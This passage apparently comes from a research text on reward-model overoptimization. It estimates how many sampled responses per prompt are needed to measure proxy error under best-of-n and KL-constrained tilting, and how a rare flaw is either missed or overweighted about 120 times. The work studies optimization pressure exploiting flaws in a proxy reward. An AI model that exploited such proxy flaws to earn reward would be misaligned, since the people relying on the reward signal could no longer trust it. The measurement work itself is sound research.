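So 600 responses per prompt would be enough up to about 2 nats, and 8,192 up to a little over 3. Averaging over 128 prompts reduces random variation but does not add the high scores missing from each pool.

Best-of-n is easier to estimate because its effective sample size is about 2N/n for N responses. With 600 responses, best-of-100 still has an effective sample size of about 12 at a KL of 3.6 nats. But the denominator of the share is the error tilt at the same KL, and the effective sample size for that tilt becomes too small first. At n = 8,192, the largest value that Aouad and colleagues tried, the estimate for each prompt depends on a single response.

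These figures assume that errors are roughly normally distributed. A pool of 8,192 responses will nearly always miss a flaw that occurs in one response in a million. If the proxy is otherwise exact, the pool then contains no error, and the share for that prompt is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. If the pool does contain one flawed response, the flaw appears about 120 times as common as it is.
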